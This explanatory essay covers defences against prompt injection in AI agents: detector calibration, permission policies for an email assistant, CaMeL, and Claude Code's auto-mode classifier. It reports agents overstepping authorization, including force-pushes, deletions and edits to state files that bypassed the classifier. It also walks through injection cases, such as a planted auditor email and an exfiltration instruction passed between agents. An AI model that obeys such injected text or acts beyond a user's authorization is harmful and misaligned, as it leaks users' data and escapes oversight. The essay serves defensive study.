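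The model's activations may be a better source of confidence scores than its words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe can read well-calibrated information about a model's accuracy from its activations. The confidence the model states in words follows an almost unrelated direction in those activations.

### Unfamiliar inputs and attacks

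A detector's error rate on one kind of input is a poor guide to its error rate on another. Biswas set the thresholds of three detectors so that each blocked 1% of harmless prompts that people had typed directly. At the same thresholds, the detectors blocked 40%, 14.5% and 2.7% of ordinary emails and tables.

Ordinary text can also hide an attack. Biswas gave the detector ProtectAI-v2 harmless-sounding instructions that would redirect an AI system, such as an order to translate its output. The average score was 0.600 when he surrounded them with 600 characters of meaningless padding, but 0.007 when he used 600 characters of a normal document instead. If the hidden instruction in Alice's document is politely worded, the rest of the document may disguise it.

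*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models gave different scores to sentences with the same meaning, and that smaller models were less consistent. Someone who can submit several wordings can therefore pick the one with the lowest score.

Liu and colleagues measured calibration on jailbreak prompts in 2024. The guard model WildGuard had an F1, which combines precision and recall, of 92.8%, but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. They cite this as a reason to doubt its reliability, and they found guard models overconfident in general. But if both figures describe the same prompts, most of WildGuard's calibration error came from too little confidence in correct answers. An F1 of 92.8% means it was wrong on at most 13% of the prompts, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers, so underconfidence accounts for at least 21 points. ECE doesn't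 distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and the difference matters a great deal when choosing a threshold.

### Referring uncertain cases

A filter doesn't have to decide every case itself. It can abstain and refer a case to a person or a slower system. Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, gives the scores at which this is worthwhile. If a referral costs C<sub>r</sub> and the reviewer is always right, the cheapest option is to

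- let the item through if p < C<sub>r</sub> ÷ C<sub>m</sub>
- block it if p > 1 − C<sub>r</sub> ÷ C<sub>fb</sub>
- refer it if p is in between.

If wrongly blocking a $5,000 transfer costs a bank $10 and having an employee check it costs $2, the bank should let the transfer through when the probability of fraud is below 2 ÷ 5,000, or 0.04%, and block it when the probability is above 1 − 2 ÷ 10, or 80%. In between, an employee should check it. This range is wide because a check is cheap compared with either error. If a check cost more than about $9.98, the bank would do better to skip checks and use a single threshold of 0.2%, blocking transfers above it and letting the rest through.

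Na's guard model made errors in 17.2% of all cases. When it referred the half it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell to 5.5%. However, referring half of all cases is rarely practical. On a service with a billion messages a day, referring even 1% would produce 10 million cases a day, which would take about 21,000 reviewers to handle at a minute per case.

Some companies can't let staff read the cases, because they have promised customers privacy. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained a second model to predict whether a filter's decision was correct. They tested it on three filters and 13 datasets, each time using a dataset excluded from the second model's training. The filters were right 58% to 69% of the time. To limit errors to 15% of the decisions they kept, the researchers could keep only 37.5% to 52% of all decisions, even with the best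 ranking for each filter. The second model's probabilities were also less well calibrated on new data, though they often still ranked decisions usefully.

Referral helps only if the filter is uncertain when it is wrong. In Biswas's tests, ProtectAI-v2 gave 144 of 263 directly typed attacks a score below 0.028. A company that referred everything scored between 0.05 and 0.80 would have let all 144 through without anyone looking at them.

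### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee and doesn't require calibrated scores. For a filter, let λ be its strictness, so that a higher λ means a lower threshold. Take n labelled attacks and let L<sub>i</sub>(λ) be 1 if the filter misses attack i at strictness λ, and 0 if it catches it. To keep the miss rate at or below a target α, choose the smallest λ for which

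(L<sub>1</sub>(λ) + … + L<sub>n</sub>(λ) + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

and call it λ̂. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the expected loss on the next attack is then at most α:

E[L<sub>n+1</sub>(λ̂)] ≤ α

The loss must never increase as the filter becomes stricter, and the strictest setting must meet the target, which it does here because it blocks everything. A technical continuity condition also applies. The n + 1 attacks must be exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having the same joint distribution in any order. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next attack as a miss, the worst case. Since the next attack is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss can't exceed their average.

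With 999 attacks and a target of 1%, the rule allows nine misses, because (9 + 1) ÷ 1,000 is 1%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the expectation is over the calibration data as well as the new item, so a particular threshold can still have a miss rate above 1%. If many companies each drew their own 999 attacks and followed the rule, their average miss rate would be at most 1%. But if scores have no ties, about 46% of the companies would have a miss rate above 1%, and a few would have one above 1.7%.

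An attacker breaks the exchangeability assumption by choosing the next input after the company has set its threshold. Suppose the filter misses exactly 1% of attacks like those in the calibration set. If an attacker finds one that it misses and sends only that, the filter misses 100% of that attacker's inputs. The theorem is still true but doesn't apply to this attacker. Adding the attack to the calibration data helps against people who copy it, but the next attacker can search for a different one.

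Rewriting prompts is enough to change the data substantially. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes a classifier that sorted prompts into one safe and 13 risky categories. Its accuracy fell from 78.5% on plain prompts to 59.1% on adversarial ones. Researchers have extended conformal methods to cases like this, for example in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) and *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), which covers jailbreaks from new sources. But a guarantee about new data requires a limit on how much the new data can differ from the old, and attackers have no reason to stay within that limit.

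The assumption is more plausible where nobody is trying to defeat the system. *CARE* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit made-up statements in medical summaries, and patients' records aren't written to fool it. A company could use the same method to limit false blocks, since harmless users don't want to be blocked. But the company would need calibration data from its own recent traffic. The thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set on curated prompts blocked too many harmless real chats in 19 of 20 combinations of filter and model.

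## Writing permissions as fixed rules

Unlike a conformal guarantee, a fixed rule about where an assistant may send files still holds when an attacker chooses the input. It applies in the same way to the first attack and the thousandth, however the attacker words them. But it is difficult to write rules that permit the work people want done and little else.

### A policy for Alice's assistant

Suppose Alice's employer writes down what her assistant may do with email. The employer first has to decide whose authority the assistant uses. If the assistant logs in as Alice, it can do everything she can, and nobody can tell her emails from its own. The employer therefore gives the assistant its own account and logs each action as "assistant, for Alice". The permission gate allows an action only if both Alice and the assistant have permission for it, so the assistant can never do more than Alice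 can and can usually do much less.

Only what Alice types while logged in counts as an instruction from her. The assistant treats emails, attachments and web pages as information, and nothing in them can add a permission. The rest of the policy can be written as a table.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reading | Alice's inbox and the shared claims mailbox, except password-reset messages |
| Sending text | Anyone at the company, and addresses on the records of customers Alice handles |
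| Sending a customer's file | Only addresses on that customer's own record |
| Volume | At most 30 emails an hour, and 5 a day to addresses outside the company |
| Spending | Recorded-delivery fees of up to $5 per email and $50 a month |
| Anything else | Refused |

Written out, the rule for sending a file outside the company is

allow send(file, address) if Alice handles customer(file), and address is on record(customer(file)), and outside emails today < 5

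The last row of the table is default deny. Mail programs have many functions that nobody thinks of when writing a policy, such as automatically forwarding all future mail to another address. The assistant can't use that function because it isn't in the table.

Software outside the model has to do the counting for the limits, because an attacker who misleads the model could also mislead it about how many emails it has sent. The limits cap the damage, though they don't separate good emails from bad ones. Even if an attacker satisfies every other rule, at most five emails a day can leave the company on Alice's behalf.

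Under this policy, Alice also answers strangers herself. If the assistant were allowed to reply to anyone who had written to her, an attacker could become a permitted recipient just by writing first.

### One request and one attack

Alice types, "Send Mr. Patel's claim file to his accountant." The assistant looks up the address and proposes to send the file there. The gate checks the proposal against the company's records, finds nothing wrong and sends the email.

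Later, Alice asks for a summary of her new mail. In one message, someone claiming to be an auditor tells the reader to send the Patel file to a compliance address. Suppose the assistant treats this as an instruction to follow and proposes to send the file.

| Check | Alice's request | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Is this Alice's session? | Yes | Yes |
| Does Alice handle this customer? | Yes | Yes |
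| Is the address on the customer's record? | Yes | No |
| Outside emails already sent today | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Result | Sent | Refused |

The attack passes every check but one, because it happens in Alice's own session and concerns a customer she handles. The attacker can't pass the remaining check by rewording the message and would have to get a new address into Mr. Patel's record.

The same check can also block an honest request from Alice. If the accountant moved to a new firm last week, Alice's request will fail until somebody updates the record. Whoever updates it should call Mr. Patel first, because an obvious next attack is to send an email claiming that his accountant has a new address.

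The rules also don't stop every attack. An injected message could still make the assistant give Alice a false summary, because the policy doesn't cover what the assistant writes to her.

### Gates, hidden tools and short-lived credentials

A policy engine is a program that stores rules like these and checks whether each proposed action complies with them. It has to run outside the model, where text that the model reads can't change it. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, built such restrictions into the operating system that coding agents ran on. Network traffic went through a proxy that the agents couldn't reconfigure, most of the file system was read-only, and every program the agents started inherited the same limits.

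The company can also hide tools that a task doesn't need. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, point out that an agent asked only to summarize an email has no use for tools that send, forward or delete. In their design, the system keeps a set s of facts established so far. Each risky tool has a set R of facts it needs in order to work and a set A of facts that authorize its use, such as "recipient confirmed". The agent may use the tool only when

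R ⊆ s and A ⊆ s

and the tool is a necessary step toward the goal. Only trusted steps, such as a confirmation by the user, may add an authorizing fact to s. In their benchmark, injected instructions never triggered a high-risk tool that the system was hiding, and tests with seven hosted models gave the same pattern. When the researchers let injected text set the authorizing fact itself, the defense collapsed.

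A credential is the digital key that the assistant presents to the mail server. If it opens the whole mailbox for a year, anyone who steals it gets the same access. A narrower credential might open only the claims mailbox, for a few minutes.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, apply this to single requests. Their gateway issues a certificate that records who made the request, which kinds of action it calls for, which records it concerns and when it expires. A sample certificate lasts five minutes. It can only take away from the permissions the agent already has:

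permissions for this request ⊆ standing permissions

If a user asks for a new entry for 23.50 and the agent proposes 2,350, the gateway rejects the entry. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one she approves, the gateway issues one certificate for the search and, after she has picked a record, another for the deletion.

### Working out what the user asked for

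The policy for Alice's assistant permits sending files every day, even on days when Alice asks only for summaries. Certificates address this weakness, but someone or something has to turn her request into a certificate. If a model does this, the gate applies a fixed rule to the model's guess.

Zhu and Wang tested how well three open-weight models guess by having each model write certificates for 55 invented requests. In a separate test, each model planned actions for 54 invented attack tasks, first with all tools available and then with only the tools that fitted the request. Finally, a deterministic check compared each proposed action with the limits of the request.

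| | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of action correct | 85% | 73% | 78% |
| Exact resource bounds correct | 58% | 18% | 18% |
| Unsafe proposals, all tools available | 50% | 89% | 93% |
| Unsafe proposals, filtered tools | 44% | 59% | 70% |
| Unsafe proposals accepted after the check | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models usually recognized the type of request, such as a deletion, but were much worse at identifying exactly which records it covered. The model that did this best still marked 86% of high-risk requests for immediate approval. Hiding tools from the models reduced the number of unsafe proposals but left many, all of which the deterministic check stopped.

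That is encouraging, but the test was small. Each model had no failures in 54 tasks, which by the rule of three is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5.6%, even if the tasks were independent. The researchers wrote both the tasks and the reference answers, and nobody else checked them.

They also tested the whole system, from request to action, by running 34 tasks three times with each model. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the system executed no unsafe actions but accepted 40 unsafe drafts for a person to review. In 24 of these, the agent had raised an amount above what the user requested. The other 16 came from attacks that disguised a deletion as the creation of a record.

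The absence of unsafe actions is weak evidence, because a gateway that refused everything would also have executed nothing unsafe. The system didn't complete any of the 108 harmless trials without review. It produced 36 usable drafts, and most of the other trials failed because the agent's calls were malformed.

Zhu and Wang then rescored the recorded trials with a stricter check on amounts and records. The number of unsafe drafts fell from 40 to zero, but the number of usable drafts also fell, from 36 to 15. They wrote this check after seeing the failures, so it might do worse on new ones.

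A company can avoid some of the guessing by not using a model to write the certificate. Zhu and Wang's format also allows certificates that come from a person or from a fixed step in an application. If Alice picks the file and the recipient from two menus, the computer already has a record of the exact bounds. But she has to do some of the work she wanted the assistant to do.

### Tracking where each value came from

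Suppose Alice asks the assistant to send a renewal quote to the address Mr. Patel gave in his last email. Her employer's policy blocks this unless the address is on his record. A company that wanted a more flexible policy would need to know where the address came from, and a check of only the finished action doesn't show that.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps track of this. It builds on an earlier proposal by Simon Willison, a software developer, to split the work between two language models. The first model reads only Alice's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program such as:

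1. messages = search_mail(sender = Patel)
2. address = extract(messages, "address for the quote")
3. send_email(address, quote)

The second model reads the emails and extracts the address in step 2, but it has no tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, a policy function allows or denies the call based on the tool's name, the arguments and their tags.

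A hidden instruction in the email can't add a fourth step that forwards Alice's mail, because the model that wrote the program never reads the email. It could make the second model return the attacker's address in step 2, but the address would still be tagged as coming from an email, so the policy could block it or require Alice to confirm it. The email can also influence which branch of a program runs. If Alice's program alerts her manager whenever a message mentions a lawsuit, an attacker can trigger the alert by mentioning one.

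In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that CaMeL ended two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. But that version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system.

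*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) also found that CaMeL substantially lowered the success rate on 112 professional tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so it may shrink further as models improve.

One reason for the failures is that the first model has to write the whole program before it sees any results. An ordinary agent can open a calendar and see how its entries are laid out, but the model writing a CaMeL program has to handle the entries correctly without seeing them first. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of every tool's output. Differences in such preparation could explain part of the gap between evaluations.

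CaMeL also uses more computation. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, the subject of *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), because the planning model has to prepare for every screen that might appear, which makes its plans very long.

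*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that the guarantee covers only what the system tracks, and identifies gaps in CaMeL's tracking. One gap involves branches that don't run. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the line that changes the variable never runs, so the variable gets no tag from the email even though its value depends on the email's contents.

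### Permitted actions that do harm

A correct rule can still be too coarse to capture what the user meant. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing mail, where an injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible email. Iyer and Babu likewise list problems their own design doesn't prevent, including misuse of a properly authorized tool and calls to a permitted tool with the wrong arguments.

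The policy for Alice's assistant has this kind of hole. The assistant may read Mr. Patel's file, and it may send text to any customer Alice handles. An attacker who is also one of her customers could email instructions to copy the details of Mr. Patel's claim into a reply. The reply would have no attached file and would go to a permitted address, so the gate would send it.

Provenance tags could fix this problem. If the interpreter marks all text derived from Mr. Patel's file, a rule can allow that text to be sent only to the addresses on his record. But the company would have to anticipate the problem, and a person reading the original table could easily miss it because each row seems sensible.

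Other harmful combinations involve the order of actions. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express a requirement about the whole task. One of their examples is that any incident ticket an agent opens must later be closed:

Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(closed(ticket)))

Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the agent's program into a diagram of every state the program could reach and checks the diagram against such rules before running anything. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it sends that path back to the planning model, which can try to repair the program. CaMeLoT assumes a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

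### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose the insurance company has an archive agent that can open every customer's file. Bob, who doesn't handle Mr. Patel's claim, asks his own assistant for the file, and it passes the request to the archive agent. If the gate checks only whether the archive agent may open the file, Bob gets it. The remedy is to pass Bob's identity along with the request and check his permission too.

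Iyer and Babu describe language-model agents as confused deputies "by construction", because they act on natural-language instructions that an attacker may have written. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents that each ran CaMeL. One could query a database, another could send messages, and a third coordinated the other two. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

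The first two agents to handle the data treated it as untrusted, as CaMeL requires. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, which took everything in those instructions as coming from its user. So the messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to the attacker, even though every agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted data source can fail in the same way. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the tags on data as it moves between agents. They tested it on 949 attacked tasks per model.

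| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, so its result on these attacks couldn't improve. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average. Both versions ran without any policies on tool arguments, so the results measure only how well the designs stop attackers from adding steps.

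### Wrong records and wrong settings

A gate will apply a correct rule to an incorrect record without signalling an error. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The record is labelled as a credit check, for which the policy allows scores up to 0.60. But the label is out of date, and the score came from a sanctions screen, where the limit is 0.52. The score may also have risen by up to 0.10 since the system stored it, which could put it above the sanctions limit.

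| What might be wrong | Highest possible score | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the score | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Only the label | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

Delattre and colleagues check every combination of plausible errors and refer the transaction to a person if any combination breaks the rule. A company that tested for each error separately would conclude that the approval was safe. Checking combinations requires a realistic estimate of how wrong the records can be, and the check can still miss violations caused by larger errors.

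The boundary can also be wrong. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organizations during security tests because people had misconfigured the boundaries of the test environments.

Alice's employer could make far more ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a former accountant's address on Mr. Patel's record or typing 500 instead of 5 for the daily limit. Neither mistake would trigger an error message, and the assistant would seem to work normally.

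### Rules widened for convenience

Strict rules make agents less useful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes the designers of several such restrictions, who acknowledge that the restrictions trade some usefulness for security. Davidovich and colleagues measured this loss of usefulness for 12 coding agents on 89 tasks. Their strictest policy limited network access to an approved list, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights.

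Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. For another 32, the benchmark's own solution no longer worked, but the researchers found one that did. In most of the extra failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution, so a user might not realize that the policy was the cause.

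People respond to such friction by loosening the rules. In its manual mode, the coding agent Claude Code asks before it runs a command unless the user has written a rule allowing it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% allow any command that starts a general-purpose programming language such as Python. It considers the second kind of rule essentially equivalent to the first, because a Python program can do nearly anything the user can.

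Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 97% of the people who had written a rule (48 of the 49.5 percentage points) had in effect allowed everything. If they are shares of the people who had written a rule, about half of those people had.

Either way, a gate with such a rule still checks every command in manual mode and gives consistent results, but it stops almost nothing. Anthropic found that 62% of users had also skipped the checks more directly at some point, by turning off permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

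## Letting a model approve an agent's actions

Anthropic built auto mode because so many people loosen or switch off the checks in Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a preview for companies on the Team plan. On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, by November auto mode was the default on every plan and cloud provider for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The exception is organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

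### From a proposed action to a decision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. In the current version, Claude Code goes through these steps in order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. It compares the action with rules that the user or the company has written. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule refers it to the user, and an "allow" rule lets it run. Auto mode ignores allow rules that are broad enough to permit almost any command, such as the Python rules described earlier.
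2. It lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, apart from certain protected files. Anthropic's reasoning is that people can review these edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and tasks that the agent wants to give to other agents.

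The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 5 by default in November) that works in two stages. It first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer.

The classifier starts with a list of actions to block, such as deleting data permanently, sending internal data outside the company, turning off logs and skipping review of changes to shared systems. It then looks for exceptions and for evidence that the user asked for the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, if a developer types "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), that doesn't authorize the agent to delete a batch of them.

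The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's proposed actions and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier to approve an action, for example with a claim that the user had implicitly agreed to it. Claude Code also removes the files and web pages the agent has read, because prompt injections come from them. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a web address and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier doesn't see the file but can still detect that the user didn't ask for the passwords to be sent anywhere.

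This design prevents the classifier from checking where an agent got its information. If Alice's assistant used such a classifier, the classifier would see the address the assistant was about to send Mr. Patel's file to, but not the customer record. It couldn't distinguish an address the assistant had looked up from one it had guessed or copied from an attacker's email. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the design resists injection. When Anthropic added the agent's words and the content it had read, the classifier became worse at catching agents that overstepped. Removing the user's messages from the original design gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

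A separate filter scans content as the agent reads it. If the content looks like a prompt injection, the filter adds a warning for the agent but doesn't remove the content.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, it ended the run if nobody was there to ask, but by November it let the agent keep working without the blocked action. If the classifier returns no usable answer, Claude Code follows the principle of default deny and blocks the action.

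A task with hundreds of actions may well include a false block, but auto mode normally lets the agent try again instead of ending the task.

### What the classifier should never approve

Users can clear most blocks by naming the action they want. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

A few rules, called hard denies, are meant to apply whatever the user says. The built-in one prohibits data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. To do that, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own hard denies.

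However, a hard deny is a plain-English description given to the classifier, so it works only if the classifier recognizes the action. For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells administrators to write a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before it runs the classifier. These rules have a different weakness, because they match the text of a command. In Anthropic's example, a rule that requires confirmation for commands beginning "git push" doesn't catch a push with an option between the two words.

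Instructions given in conversation are less dependable than either. If a developer tells the agent not to push any code, the classifier treats this as a reason to block. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and if it drops that message, the restriction disappears.

### Anthropic's error rates from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. One set, the "overeager" actions, came from real sessions in which the agent tried to help but did more than the user had authorized. Another consisted of synthetic attempts to leak sensitive data.

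| | False blocks, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

As in the cascades described earlier, the second stage can only clear actions that the first stage flagged, so it lowers false blocks and raises misses. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage would flag 850, and the second would clear 810 of those, or 95%. The second stage also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that reached it (10.4 of 93.4 percentage points), and each of those became a miss.

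The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also include only those that an employee refused at the time or that someone flagged afterwards. They leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognize.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to the code), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated a user's approval of one earlier action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

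These are errors about authorization, which the classifier has to infer from a conversation. A permission record would settle what the user authorized. The models that Zhu and Wang tested had similar trouble working out exactly what a user had authorized.

Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully review every action. Whether it is an improvement therefore depends on how carefully people actually review actions.

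### How well people review the same commands

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's March figures, and 97% according to its August figures. A perfectly careful person would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, so they don't agree to everything. But many probably suffer from approval fatigue, which means they stop reading prompts after approving a long series of harmless ones.

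Anthropic paid a research vendor to test this directly. The vendor had 1,053 professional testers do coding work in a prepared environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.)

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The rest of this table follows from Anthropic's figures on how often one caught a command that the other let through.

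| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because they caught just six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. The results also fit with approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

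The study's testers worked in an artificial workspace and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But people who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than usual. Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and it doesn't report how many different commands the study used. If there were only a few, the 89% is less certain than the number of testers suggests.

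The study also doesn't measure false blocks, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from March suggests that auto mode doesn't come close to blocking everything, but it comes from a different test and an earlier version.

I find the result for people more convincing than the exact size of the gap. Real work would have to be very different from the test environment for a 13.6% detection rate to rise to a dependable level. But the testers were reviewing a stream of routine prompts, so the study provides little evidence about someone who approves one production change a week.

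### Evidence from real sessions and outside attackers

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

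This is encouraging because it concerns real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had less risky tasks or more experience. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented nothing.

About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block by the classifier. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false blocks alone could produce the same figure. At a false block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of including a block. To know whether the classifier stopped anything dangerous, one would have to check what it blocked.

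In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety problems, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic a set of those that got past the classifier. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public and whether the user had unsaved work.

Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is better evidence, since it suggests that Anthropic's changes work beyond the examples it had seen. Anthropic doesn't say whether the false block rate changed, and it warns against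 taking 7% as the miss rate in normal use.

### When the request is ambiguous

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the independent test with the worst results for auto mode, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each request has a clear purpose but leaves something open, such as exactly which items it covers.

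For example, a user asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The system contains that job and several with similar names, including someone else's. A fixed rule determines which jobs the agent may touch, based on ticket number, owner and environment. The researchers ran auto mode in April 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and examined every action that changed something.

| Actions | Unauthorized | Of these, let through | Miss rate | False block rate |
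|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 that the classifier saw | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that it didn't see | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| All 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%. Edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review, made up 36.8% of the actions. In the tests, this folder contained files that represented the system's state, such as a list of stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it often edited the list instead. This had the same effect as the command but bypassed the classifier, though the agent wasn't trying to avoid it.

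That route is probably more common in this benchmark than in ordinary programming, because the researchers simulated the services with local files. But some companies control real servers through files in a project folder, and a harmful edit there may take effect before anyone reviews it. In November, edits inside the project folder still skipped the classifier, except for protected files.

Even when the classifier saw the action, it was nearly useless overall at telling authorized actions from unauthorized ones. It blocked 30% of the unauthorized actions and 32% of the authorized ones. Counting edits as well, auto mode did help with job cancellations, blocking 15 of 32 unauthorized ones and only 6 of 57 authorized ones. For service restarts, it blocked 1 of 4 unauthorized actions and 13 of 40 authorized ones.

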